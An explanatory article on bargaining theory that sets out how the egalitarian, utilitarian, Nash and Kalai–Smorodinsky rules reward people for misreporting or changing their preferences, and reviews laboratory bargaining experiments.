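# Incentives to misreport or change one's own preferences in bargaining and contracts

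## What is a bargaining rule, and what does it need to know about the parties?

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, studies how people divide the gains from an agreement. A bargaining rule is a function that takes the parties' preferences, written as numbers, and the outcome if talks fail, and returns one agreement. *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash, founded the modern theory and assumed that each party fully knows the other's tastes. Without that assumption, somebody has to ask the parties what they want, and the parties know that their answers will affect the agreement. They then have a reason to misreport their preferences, or even to change them.

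Suppose Ann and Ben can share $100 if they agree on a split and get nothing otherwise. A mediator who wants them to benefit equally asks each of them how many points a dollar is worth to them, on a scale that is supposed to mean the same for both. If both answer "one", each gets $50. If Ann answers "two" and Ben answers "one", an even split would give Ann 100 points and Ben 50, so the mediator shifts money to Ben until their points are equal. Ann then gets $33.33 and Ben gets $66.67, which is about 67 points each. Changing only Ann's answer therefore moves $16.67 from her to Ben.

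### The parts of a bargaining problem

The points in the example are values of a utility function, which represents a party's preferences over outcomes and over lotteries between outcomes. These numbers contain more information than a ranking, because a lottery's utility must equal the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Suppose Ben is indifferent between $25 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. If $0 has utility 0 for him and $100 has utility 100, then $25 has utility 50. Ben is risk-averse, because he would accept $25 in place of a gamble worth $50 on average. A risk-neutral person would accept no less than $50 for it. If a person values every gamble at its average payout, that person's utility is linear in money.

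The 0 and the 100 were arbitrary. Nash notes that if u represents someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. Changing b moves the zero point and changing a changes the unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different zero points and units to describe the same temperatures. Ben's answers to questions about lotteries therefore can't, on their own, show how large one of his units is compared with one of Ann's.

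Each possible agreement can be plotted as a pair of utilities, with Ann's on one axis and Ben's on the other. The attainable set consists of these pairs and those that lotteries between agreements would yield. If Ann and Ben each get one point of utility per dollar, the set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100). The disagreement point is the pair of utilities they get if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any party can bring about the disagreement point alone by refusing.

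The surplus is what the parties can gain together over the disagreement point. For Ann and Ben it is the full $100. If Ann had a separate offer of $20 that she would lose by agreeing, the surplus would be $80. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off. Every split that hands out the whole $100 is Pareto optimal, including the one that gives Ann everything. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every party at least its disagreement utility. If Ann had the $20 offer, a split that left her $10 would not be individually rational.

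A bargaining rule takes the attainable set and the disagreement point and picks one point in the set. Kıbrıs explains that such a rule can be read as a prediction of what rational bargainers will settle on or as a prescription that an arbitrator might follow. On either reading, two negotiations with the same attainable set and disagreement point get the same solution, however different they are in substance. Critics have objected to this feature, which also means that the rule's only information about what the parties want comes from their utility functions.

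The mediator could ask nothing and give each party $50. That works well enough for cash, but much worse for goods the parties value differently. In Nash's example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, while Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and the book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill's utility rises from 12 to 24 and Jack's from 6 to 11, each on his own scale. Finding this trade requires knowing what the goods are worth to each of them.

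### Four rules

A deal gives Ann utility u and Ben utility v, and their disagreement utilities are u₀ and v₀. To compute the rules, suppose that both disagreement utilities are zero and that a dollar is worth a points to Ann and b points to Ben. If Ann gets x of the $100 and Ben gets the rest, her gain is ax and his is b(100 − x).

The egalitarian rule chooses the highest attainable point at which both parties gain equally, so that u − u₀ = v − v₀. Setting ax equal to b(100 − x) gives x = 100b/(a + b), which is the mediator's method from the opening example. All the money is distributed here, but the rule is not always Pareto optimal. If no deal could give Ben more than 10 points, the rule would limit Ann to 10 as well, even if she could have 100 without making him worse off.

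The utilitarian rule maximises the sum u + v. In the example the sum is 100b + (a − b)x, so the whole $100 goes to whoever gets more points from a dollar, and if a = b every split is equally good. The formula does not include the disagreement point, so the rule can leave a party worse off than with no deal unless one restricts the choice to individually rational outcomes.

The Nash rule maximises the product of the gains, (u − u₀)(v − v₀), over the individually rational outcomes. Here the product is ab·x(100 − x). The factor ab changes the size of the product but not where it peaks, so the rule gives x = 50 whatever a and b are.

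The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also needs u₁ and v₁, the most each party could get in any individually rational deal. It gives each party the same fraction of its largest attainable gain, by choosing the highest point at which (u − u₀)/(u₁ − u₀) = (v − v₀)/(v₁ − v₀). Ann's largest gain is 100a and Ben's is 100b, so the fractions are x/100 and (100 − x)/100. Setting them equal again gives x = 50.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same outcome when both utility functions are linear, but differ when one is curved. In the last column of the table, Ben is risk-averse as described above, with a utility of 10√y for y dollars, and Ann is risk-neutral, with a utility of one point per dollar.

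| Ann's share of the $100 | One point per dollar for each | Two points per dollar for Ann, one for Ben | Ann risk-neutral, Ben risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | $50 | $33.33 | $61.80 |
| Utilitarian | any split | $100 | $75 |
| Nash | $50 | $50 | $66.67 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $50 | $50 | $61.80 |

Kıbrıs calculates the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky figures for a different example with the same arithmetic, in which the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff rate.

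The disagreement point matters too. If Ann has the $20 offer and both parties get one point per dollar, the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all give her $60, which is her $20 fallback plus half of the $80 surplus. The utilitarian rule still ranks the splits equally.

### Which rules compare one person's utility with another's

The zero point of a party's utility function doesn't affect the outcome under any of the four rules. If Ben adds 1,000 to every number in his utility function, his disagreement utility also rises by 1,000, so his gain over disagreement from each deal is unchanged. The utilitarian sum rises by 1,000 for every deal, so the same deal still has the highest sum.

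Changing the unit, for example by doubling Ann's numbers, changes the egalitarian and utilitarian deals but not the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky deals. Nash required a rule to be unaffected by the unit, a property called scale invariance, because the doubled function represents the same preferences and so ought to produce the same deal. He showed that only his rule combines scale invariance with Pareto optimality, equal treatment of parties in symmetrical positions, and the condition that removing agreements other than the chosen one does not change the choice. The egalitarian rule lacks scale invariance, but it has an advantage over the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, which is that no party ever loses when the attainable set grows.

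Applying the egalitarian or utilitarian rule assumes that the ratio of Ann's gain to Ben's gain is a meaningful number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this a unit comparison. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes bargaining theory as split over whether people's utilities can be compared. On one view, the utilities of different people have no common meaning, so it makes no sense to add or equate them. On the other, they measure something concrete, such as how much each person would pay for a share of the pie.

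One could try to create a common unit by running everyone's scale from their worst outcome to their best. The standard objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is about expensive tastes. It is not obviously fair to count a modest person on cheap food as just as well off as somebody whom only caviar satisfies. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does a similar rescaling. It sets each party's disagreement utility to 0 and the utility of its best individually rational outcome to 1, then applies the egalitarian rule. The Nash rule can also be described in terms of rescaling. Rachmilevitch uses a result, which he credits to the economist John Harsanyi, that for any two-party problem (with a smoothly curved frontier, in the version he uses) some rescaling of the utilities makes the egalitarian, utilitarian and Nash rules all choose the same point.

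The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules in effect use a rate of exchange between Ann's utility and Ben's, which they calculate from the attainable set and the disagreement point. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules instead take the rate from the numbers that the parties supply. As a result, a party that scales all its numbers up or down by the same factor can change the deal under the egalitarian and utilitarian rules but not under the other two. A party that misstates its attitude to risk changes the shape of the attainable set, which can change the deal under any of the four rules, as the last column of the table suggests.

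### Utility reports as a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote the sentence in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* and remark that people have since stretched it to cover much more. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which the Unintended Consequences blog post *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* attributes to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

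Manheim and Garrabrant classify the ways this happens. Some require no ill will. The measure may contain noise, it may track the goal in ordinary cases but diverge from it in extreme ones, or intervening may disturb the link between measure and goal. The variant they call adversarial requires a second agent, with its own goals, who acts on the measure or on whatever feeds into it.

A reported utility function is open to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. The mediator cares how well Ann and Ben will really do but can only see their answers. Those answers might be a decent guide in a survey with nothing at stake. Once the mediator uses them to divide money, Ann and Ben each have a reason to give the answers that benefit them most, which may not be the true ones. Goodhart was writing about regularities in economic data, which a single mediation between two people doesn't have, so his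 law applies here by analogy, though the adversarial mechanism is the same.

Ann and Ben can influence the deal in several ways, and it matters which one they choose.

A party misreports when it states a utility function other than its own but still judges the result by its own. For example, Ben falsely tells the mediator that a dollar is worth half a point to him, but his preferences stay the same, and he judges his share by them.

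A party changes its preferences when it actually acquires a different utility function, or appoints an agent or successor that has one. The preferences it then reports are accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a historically doubtful story in which British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill them. The dead cobras were real, and so is the caviar lover's discontent with cheap food, even if he took up caviar with the next negotiation in mind. Unlike misreporting, preference change also raises the question of whether to judge the deal by the party's old preferences or its new ones.

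Altering the disagreement point means changing what will happen if the talks fail. Ann might find the $20 offer, or arrange for a breakdown to cost Ben money. Neither party's preferences change, and neither needs to lie about them. When every party chooses its fallback action to improve its bargaining position, the resulting disagreement point is called a threat point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies compromise between agents who cannot communicate, treats the choice between a threat point and a more peaceful fallback as an open problem.

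A rule is strategyproof if, whatever the others report, no party can get a deal it truly prefers by misreporting its utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the equivalent manipulation in elections, where a voter submits a false ranking and so gets a winner that he or she truly prefers. The mediator who hands out $50 each without asking anything has a strategyproof rule. So does a mediator who gives each party its fallback in dollars and then half of the remaining money, because no answer about the value of a dollar can change that split. But Ann still gets $10 more under the second rule if she finds the $20 offer before the meeting.

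## Why does favouring the worse-off party reward looking worse off?

When Ann told the mediator that a dollar was worth two points to her, the egalitarian rule cut her share from $50 to $33.33. A lower answer would raise her share. Suppose a dollar is really worth one point to each of them and Ben says so, but Ann claims it is worth a quarter of a point. The rule gives her 100b/(a + b) dollars, where a and b are now the two claims, so she gets 100/1.25 = $80 and Ben gets $20. Each gains 20 points according to their claims, but Ann really gains 80 points and Ben 20.

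The mediator wants equal gains, and Ann appears to need four times as many dollars as Ben to gain as much as he does. If she claimed to gain one tenth as much from each dollar as Ben, she would get $90.91, and if she claimed one hundredth, she would get $99.01. The smaller her claim, the closer her share comes to $100. Ann is only lying in this example, but she could also make a low claim true by acquiring costly tastes.

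### Where understatement stops

Ben can do the same. If he expects Ann to claim 1/4, he can claim 1/16 and get the $80 himself. Ann can respond by claiming 1/64. Whatever the other party claims, a lower claim brings more money, so no pair of claims is an equilibrium, where neither party could gain by changing its own claim alone.

The race ends if the mediator refuses to believe any claim below some floor, say 1/10. Each party then does best to claim exactly 1/10 whatever the other does, and they split the money evenly. Honest answers would give the same split if both valued money equally. But if a dollar is worth two points to Ann and one to Ben, honest answers would give Ann $33.33 and Ben $66.67, while claiming 1/10 still gets them $50 each. The mediator hears the same two answers whatever the truth is, and could have given each of them $50 without asking.

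The even split also depends on both parties having the same floor. If Ann could plausibly claim 1/10, but Ben couldn't go below 1/2 because he has told too many people how much he likes money, Ann would get $83.33. The party that can plausibly understate further then has the advantage.

### Comparing levels instead of gains

Some rules favour the party that has less in total rather than the one that gains less from the deal. One form of the maximin rule chooses the deal that makes the lowest final utility as high as possible. Unlike the egalitarian rule, it depends on the zero point of each utility function.

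Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100. Each starts with 100 points, and each dollar adds one point. If they claim to start at s and t, the maximin rule equalises their claimed final levels by setting s + x = t + (100 − x), where x is Ann's money. Her share is therefore (100 + t − s)/2, as long as that lies between $0 and $100. If both are honest, she gets $50. If only Ann lies and claims to start at 60, she gets $70. Each point she hides earns her 50 cents, up to the whole $100 if she claims to start at zero.

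Ben can undercut Ann by claiming to be in debt, and she can then claim a deeper debt, so again there is no equilibrium without a floor on claims. If the mediator rejects claims of debt, both claim to start at zero and get $50 each. If Ann really starts at 100 points and Ben at 20, honest answers would have given Ben $90 and left both with 110. When both claim zero, Ann ends up with 150 and Ben with 70. Aid for the poorest applicant creates the same incentive, as do clauses that compensate whoever reports the larger loss.

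### The utilitarian rule rewards the opposite lie

Under the utilitarian rule, a party gains by appearing to enjoy money a great deal. With linear utilities, the party with the higher claim takes the whole $100, so the rules are easier to compare if each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Let y dollars give Ann a√y points and Ben b√y points, where a and b are again the values they claim, and both true values are 1.

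The utilitarian rule maximises a√x + b√(100 − x). At the maximum, one more dollar must add as much for Ann as for Ben, so a/(2√x) = b/(2√(100 − x)), which gives x = 100a²/(a² + b²). If Ann claims a = 4 and Ben claims b = 1, she gets 1600/17, or about $94. The egalitarian rule sets a√x equal to b√(100 − x), which gives x = 100b²/(a² + b²), the same formula with a and b swapped.

| Ann's claim (Ben claims 1) | Egalitarian, linear utilities | Egalitarian, square-root utilities | Utilitarian, square-root utilities |
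|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $20.00 | $5.88 | $94.12 |
| 2 | $33.33 | $20.00 | $80.00 |
| 1 (true) | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1/2 | $66.67 | $80.00 | $20.00 |
| 1/4 | $80.00 | $94.12 | $5.88 |

The direction of the lie depends on what the rule compares. The egalitarian rule compares the parties' total gains and gives more money to the party whose gain is smaller, so each party has reason to understate its gain. The utilitarian rule compares what the next dollar would add for each party and gives it to the one for whom it adds more, so each has reason to overstate what a dollar adds. Overstatement has no natural limit either, so if both parties' claims are capped at the same level, both claim the maximum and split the money evenly.

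### Dividing several goods

One defence is to stop the parties from choosing their own unit of utility. The website Spliddit, which helps people divide things such as an inheritance, gives every user 1,000 points to spread over the objects, so nobody can report a low value for every object. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, study what users can still gain by lying when the objects are divisible and a person's utility is the sum of the values of what they receive.

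Their version of the egalitarian rule scales each person's reported values so that the whole pile is worth 100%. It then looks for a Pareto optimal division in which everyone receives the same percentage, by their own reports. If there is none, it makes the lowest percentage as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. This scaling is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rescaling for the case where nobody gets anything without an agreement. It makes the choice of unit irrelevant, but people can still lie about how much they value one item relative to another.

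Their numerical example has three people and four goods. With names added, the true values are as follows.

| | Wine | Oil | Grain | Salt | Whole pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Cora | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

A natural division gives Ann the wine, Ben the oil and Cora the grain, and splits the salt between Ben and Cora. Ann then has 3/5 (60%) of her total, while Ben and Cora each have 5/9 (55.6%) of theirs. The egalitarian rule takes 4/59 of the wine from Ann and divides it between the other two, which leaves all three at 55.9%.

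Ann can keep all of her wine by reporting its value as 2.5 instead of 3. Her reported total falls to 4.5, so the wine appears to give her 2.5/4.5 = 55.6% of that total, the same percentage as the others. She can also do this by leaving the wine at 3 and raising the oil and the grain, which she does not receive, to 1.2 each. If she reports 2 for the wine, she appears to be behind the others, so the rule gives her all the wine plus about 7% of the oil and 7% of the grain.

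Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that this works in general. A person gains by understating the value of goods they receive in full and overstating the value of goods they don't receive at all, as long as the lie is too small to change which goods each person gets a share of. The liar needs to know very little about the others. The researchers compare the lie to the familiar bargaining tactic of playing down the other side's concessions and exaggerating one's own.

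With chores, people exaggerate the burden of the ones they do and play down the burden of the ones they avoid. This is the reverse of how they misreport goods, because a high number now means a heavy burden. Suppose cooking is a burden of 1 and cleaning a burden of 2 for Ann, and the reverse for Ben. If they are honest, Ann does all the cooking, Ben does all the cleaning, and each bears a third of his or her total burden. If Ann reports 1.5 for cooking instead of 1, Ben has to take over about 9% of the cooking. With both goods and chores, the liar appears to be doing worse out of the division than he or she really is.

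The paper compares this rule with the competitive rule, which gives everyone the same budget of artificial money and finds prices at which people want to buy exactly what is available. When the items are goods, the Nash rule chooses the same division. In the example, each person has a budget of 1, and the wine is priced at 1, the oil and the grain at 0.6 each, and the salt at 0.8. Ann spends everything on the wine. Ben buys the oil and half the salt, and Cora buys the grain and the other half of the salt.

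Under these prices Ann gains nothing by exaggerating how much she likes oil. Wine gives her 3 points per unit of money, so unless she reports more than 1.8 for the oil, she still appears to prefer wine and the division stays the same. This removes the incentive for the lies that are hardest to detect, because it is hard to check afterwards how much someone would have enjoyed something they never received.

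Under the competitive rule, a person can still gain by lying about the goods they receive, but it is harder to tell which lie will help. In another of their examples, a person whose true value for a good is α does best to report √α, which overstates the value if α is below 1 and understates it if α is above 1. In general, whether to overstate or understate depends on everyone's values, so a liar needs to know a good deal about the others. This makes gaining from a lie harder in practice but does not rule it out.

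In the example, the egalitarian rule gives Ann a reason to hide the salt as well as to lie about the wine. Without salt, she would keep all of her wine. Once salt is discovered, she loses some of the wine, even though she doesn't want salt. Because it rescales to the whole pile, the egalitarian rule no longer guarantees that nobody loses when more becomes attainable. The competitive rule does guarantee this for goods. For chores, however, the competitive rule can allow many divisions of the same list, and any way of choosing one will sometimes make the division jump after a tiny change in the reports. Bogomolnaia and colleagues therefore consider the egalitarian rule more practical for chores, even though profitable lies are easier to find under it.

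### Does it pay to be the poorer side in real bargaining?

Most people bargain without a mediator who applies a formula. Whether looking worse off helps them depends on whether the other side responds to it, and a series of laboratory experiments gives some evidence on whether people do. In one experiment, by Nydegger and Owen, pairs of students divided 60 poker chips, each worth one cent to one student and two cents to the other. Both students knew this. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the student who got one cent per chip and 20 to the other, so that each got 40 cents. That is the egalitarian split with money as the common unit. The Nash rule, if utility is linear in money, would have given them 30 chips each.

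Critics could reply that nobody knows the students' utility for money. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an experiment, first published in 1979, that avoids this problem. Two players bargained over how to divide lottery tickets. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning his or her own prize and otherwise won nothing. If the players failed to agree in time, both got nothing. Since each player could only win the prize or get nothing, we can set the utility of the prize at 1 and of nothing at 0. A player's utility then equals his or her share of the tickets, whatever the player's attitude to risk. The Nash rule therefore predicts an even split of the tickets, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know each other's prize.

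The players sat at separate terminals and exchanged typed messages without learning whom they faced. In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. When each player knew only his or her own prize, they split the tickets almost evenly, with the player with the smaller prize 2.5 percentage points behind on average. When both knew both prizes, that player averaged 34.6 points ahead, roughly a 67–33 split. Equal expected winnings would have required 75–25. Individual agreements varied a good deal around these averages, since agreements in such games tended to cluster at equal tickets and at equal expected money (Roth 1986, *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*).

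In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) tested whose knowledge of the prizes mattered. One player had a prize of $20 and the other a prize of $5. Each of the 100 tickets adds 20 cents to the first player's expected winnings or 5 cents to the second's, so the formula 100b/(a + b), with a = 5 and b = 20, gives the player with the $5 prize 80 tickets. The experimenters varied who knew both prizes and whether this was common knowledge, meaning that both players knew who knew what, knew that the other knew it, and so on. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* list how often the players failed to agree.

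| Who knew both prizes | Where agreements clustered (tickets for the $5 player) | No agreement, with common knowledge | No agreement, without common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 50 | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 50 and 80 | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 50 and 80 | 17% | 26% |

Agreements clustered at 80 tickets for the $5 player only when that player knew both prizes. According to Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, agreements in those conditions moved more than halfway from equal tickets towards equal expected money, which would mean more than 65 tickets for the $5 player. Whether the $20 player knew both prizes made little difference to the split, and that player had no incentive to share the information.

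Players could reveal their prizes, but the $20 players usually refused. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, and most of them still settled for 50 tickets. Crawford argues that people simply trying to be fair would not hide their prizes. In his account, ideas of fairness help the two sides coordinate on one of many possible deals, and a player can influence which idea they use by withholding information. So the richer side gains by concealing that it is richer, which is the counterpart of Ann's understatement. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* reports a related result from a later experiment with take-it-or-leave-it offers between buyers and sellers, which varied who knew how much there was to divide.

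Whether looking poorer helps a player depends on the unit of comparison. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews a version of the lottery game in which the experimenters stated the prizes in chips. Each player knew the money value of their own chips, but in one condition knew only the number of the opponent's chips. Having fewer chips did not then bring a player more tickets. A smaller prize in money did, although the players could have made the same arguments about chips. Roth and Schoumaker think that such information works through the players' expectations of what the other side will accept. In their own experiment, players who had come to expect different splits then got different splits in the same kind of game.

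In all of these games, the claim to have the smaller prize was true. But an opponent who cannot see a player's prize cannot tell whether such a claim is true. Disagreement was most frequent, at 33%, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player knew only their own, and neither knew what the other knew. Roth points out that the $5 player then could not tell whether the opponent really doubted that the prize was only $5 or was pretending to as a tactic.

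In the conditions without common knowledge, Roth found that the extra disagreements cancelled the better terms, so $5 players who knew both prizes did no better overall than those who knew only their own. The numbers in the table make this plausible. A player who gets 50 tickets per agreement and fails to agree 8% of the time averages 46 tickets. With a failure rate of 33%, a player needs nearly 69 tickets per agreement to reach the same average. With common knowledge, the corresponding failure rates were 14% and 19%, so about 53 tickets per agreement would have been enough to match the average of players who knew only their own prize. If the $5 players also got more than 65 tickets per agreement in that condition, as Crawford's summary suggests, they came out well ahead.

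## Do the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules remove the incentive to misreport?

In Roth and Murnighan's games, players with the smaller prize could get extra tickets because people compared their winnings in money. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't compare the parties' gains in a common unit, so looking worse off no longer helps. Ann got $80 under the egalitarian rule by claiming that a dollar was worth only a quarter of a point to her, but the same claim leaves her with $50 under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Claiming to start in debt doesn't help either, because neither rule depends on the zero point of a party's utility scale.

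Ann can still lie about the shape of her utility function. Suppose the mediator sets everyone's utility at 0 for no money and 1 for $100. Ann can then report a utility of 0.29, 0.5 or 0.71 for $50. If she reports 0.71, she is claiming to be indifferent between $50 for certain and a 71% chance of $100. The outcome under both rules depends on such claims about her preferences between gambles.

### Why risk aversion costs money

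Let x be Ann's fraction of the $100, and let her utility be xᵃ and Ben's (1 − x)ᵇ, where a and b are now exponents. An exponent of 1 makes utility a straight line, while an exponent below 1 makes it concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last and the person is risk-averse. The risk-averse Ben of the first example, who would take $25 in place of a coin toss for $100 or nothing, has an exponent of 1/2.

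The Nash rule maximises xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ, which peaks where a/x = b/(1 − x), so Ann's fraction x is a/(a + b). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets xᵃ equal to (1 − x)ᵇ, because each party's largest attainable gain is 1. With exponents of 1 for Ann and 1/2 for Ben, Ann gets $66.67 under the Nash rule and $61.80 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, as in the comparison of the four rules. The table shows how Ben's share shrinks as he becomes more risk-averse.

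| Ben's exponent (Ann's is 1) | Sure sum he would take for the coin toss | Ben's share, Nash | Ben's share, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1/2 | $25.00 | $33.33 | $38.20 |
| 1/4 | $6.25 | $20.00 | $27.55 |

Under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, a party gains if a more risk-averse opponent with the same ranking of outcomes replaces the old one. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this holds generally when two parties divide things that involve no risk.

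Under the Nash rule, attitudes to risk affect the split even when the sum to be divided is certain. If u is Ann's utility from her share and v is Ben's from his, and both are zero without a deal, the rule maximizes the product uv, which peaks where u′/u = v′/v. Each ratio is the proportion by which another dollar would raise that party's gain, and roughly the largest risk of losing the whole deal that the party would accept for that dollar. At an even split, Ann would accept a risk of about 2% and Ben only about 1%. The Nash rule gives more to the party that would accept the larger risk, until the two risks are equal. With $66.67 for Ann and $33.33 for Ben, both are 1.5%.

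Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Ben loses because he looks easy to satisfy. A concave utility function that starts at 0 and ends at 1 lies above the straight line between those points, so any sum in between gives him a larger fraction of his greatest gain than it would if his utility were linear. By his own numbers, $38.20 gives him 61.8% of what $100 would.

Under both rules, a party's attitude to the risk of the talks breaking down matters more than its attitude to other risks. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that one person can be more cautious than another about every gamble except those that might end in no deal, or in something about as bad, and still get more from every opponent. Someone who refuses to bet on horses is therefore not necessarily a weak bargainer.

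Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, ran three laboratory experiments whose results supported the prediction that risk aversion is a disadvantage in bargaining. But they thought the effect might be smaller, with the payoffs they used, than the pull of focal points in earlier experiments, such as equal lottery tickets or equal expected money.

### When risk aversion helps

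The prediction has an exception, which the experiments also supported. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) covers agreements that are gambles and might leave a party worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will accept that risk.

Suppose Ben wants to buy a design from Ann for a fixed fee. The design will bring him $200 or nothing, with equal probability. He has $100 in savings, and Ann has no other use for the design. If both are risk-neutral, a fee of f gives Ann a gain of f and Ben an average gain of 100 − f, so the Nash rule, which maximizes the product of their gains, sets the fee at $50. If Ben's utility is instead the square root of his wealth, he would refuse any fee above $75, because the chance of losing the fee would outweigh the chance of a profit. The Nash rule then sets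 the fee at about $40, so risk aversion saves him about $10.

A risk-averse Ben therefore wants to appear risk-neutral when they are dividing cash, but a risk-neutral Ben wants to appear risk-averse when he is buying the design. Roth and Rothblum work out when risk aversion helps, harms or makes no difference under the Nash rule, for games in which the disagreement outcome is certain.

*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* reports laboratory evidence consistent with this. A residual claimant keeps whatever is left after paying the others, as Ben does with the design. The paper finds that such parties can benefit in bargaining from being exposed to risk.

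Appearing cautious can also help a bargainer for reasons unrelated to risky agreements. In Martin Osborne's model, neither side has full information about the other, and each can hold out in the hope that the other gives in. A person in this situation may want to do something that makes him look more risk-averse than he is. The advice to appear bold therefore depends on whether the Nash rule, or something like it, accurately describes how the parties reach a deal.

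### The best lie for a party that must look risk-averse

In the $100 example, suppose the mediator accepts any report that is increasing, since everyone knows that Ann and Ben like money, and concave, since nobody would believe that either of them enjoys gambling. Crawford and Varian (1979) studied this case in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Under the Nash rule, reporting a straight line is a dominant strategy, meaning that each party does best to report one whatever the other reports.

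The argument compares a straight line with any other concave report u that Ann might make, where u(0) = 0. The slope of a concave function falls as x rises, so its average slope between 0 and x is at least as large as its slope at x. This means u(x)/x ≥ u′(x), so u′(x)/u(x) ≤ 1/x. For a straight line, the ratio is exactly 1/x. The straight line therefore makes Ann appear willing to run at least as large a risk of breakdown at every split as u does. The rule gives her at least as much under the straight line as under u, and she can use this lie without knowing anything about Ben.

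A straight-line utility function is also Ann's best report when the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is used to divide cash. It is the lowest of the concave functions that run from 0 to 1, so reporting it makes any given sum count as the smallest possible fraction of her greatest gain.

Kıbrıs works out a small version of the game for his tariff negotiation, using the Nash rule and a few possible reports. Expressed as Ann's share of the $100, his numbers are as follows.

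| | Ben reports a straight line | Ben reports a square root |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports a straight line | $50.00 | $66.67 |
| Ann reports a square root | $33.33 | $50.00 |

Ann does better in the top row whichever column Ben chooses, and Ben does better in the left column whichever row Ann chooses, so they end up with $50 each. If Ben really has a square-root utility, he gets $16.67 more by lying than he would by being honest. Ann's true utility is a straight line, so she can't gain by lying.

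The requirement that reports be concave limits exaggeration in the same way as the floor on claims about the value of a dollar. Both parties report as little caution as it allows, so the mediator again learns nothing from their answers. The resulting even split may look fairer than the split honest reports would produce, since Ben no longer gets less for being cautious.

For several goods, the counterpart of the straight line is the least concave utility function that fits a party's ranking of the possible bundles. If everyone already knows these rankings, each party does best under the Nash rule to report that function. *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions* (Kannai, 1977) covers this case. For example, suppose Ann's ranking depends only on the product of her amounts of wine and oil. Both the fourth root and the square root of that product represent her ranking,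 but she does best to report the square root because it is less concave, and any higher power would not be concave. When parties can also misstate their rankings, no single report is best against every report the other party might make, as *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) notes.

### Claiming to enjoy risk

A party willing to lie about its attitude to risk has little reason to stop at claiming risk neutrality. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, points out that an arbitrator might require concave utility reports, but two people who bargain alone have nobody to enforce this. He lets each party report any continuous, increasing utility function, so a party can also claim to prefer a gamble to receiving its average payout for certain.

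Such claims can make the attainable set non-convex, so that a lottery between two deals would suit both parties better than any deal in between. In that case, a coin toss decides who gets everything in Gómez's game. Otherwise, the Nash rule applies.

Suppose that Ann's true utility is linear, Ben's is a square root, and Ben reports his honestly. If Ann is also honest, the Nash rule gives her $66.67. If she instead reports 1 − √(1 − x), where x is her fraction of the $100, she appears to love risk, because her reported utility for $50 is only 0.29 instead of 0.5. Ben's reported utility is √(1 − x), so the two reported utilities add up to 1 for every split, and their product is highest when both equal 0.5. Ben's utility is 0.5 when he gets $25, so Ann gets $75.

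Ann can't push Ben any lower in this game. Whenever the Nash rule applies, it gives each party at least half of its reported utility range. Each party's report thus sets a minimum, the sum at which its reported utility reaches half of that range. If Ann's and Ben's minimums add up to more than $100, they get the coin toss. According to Gómez, Sobel (1981) was the first to recognize, in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, how much this guarantee matters when parties misreport.

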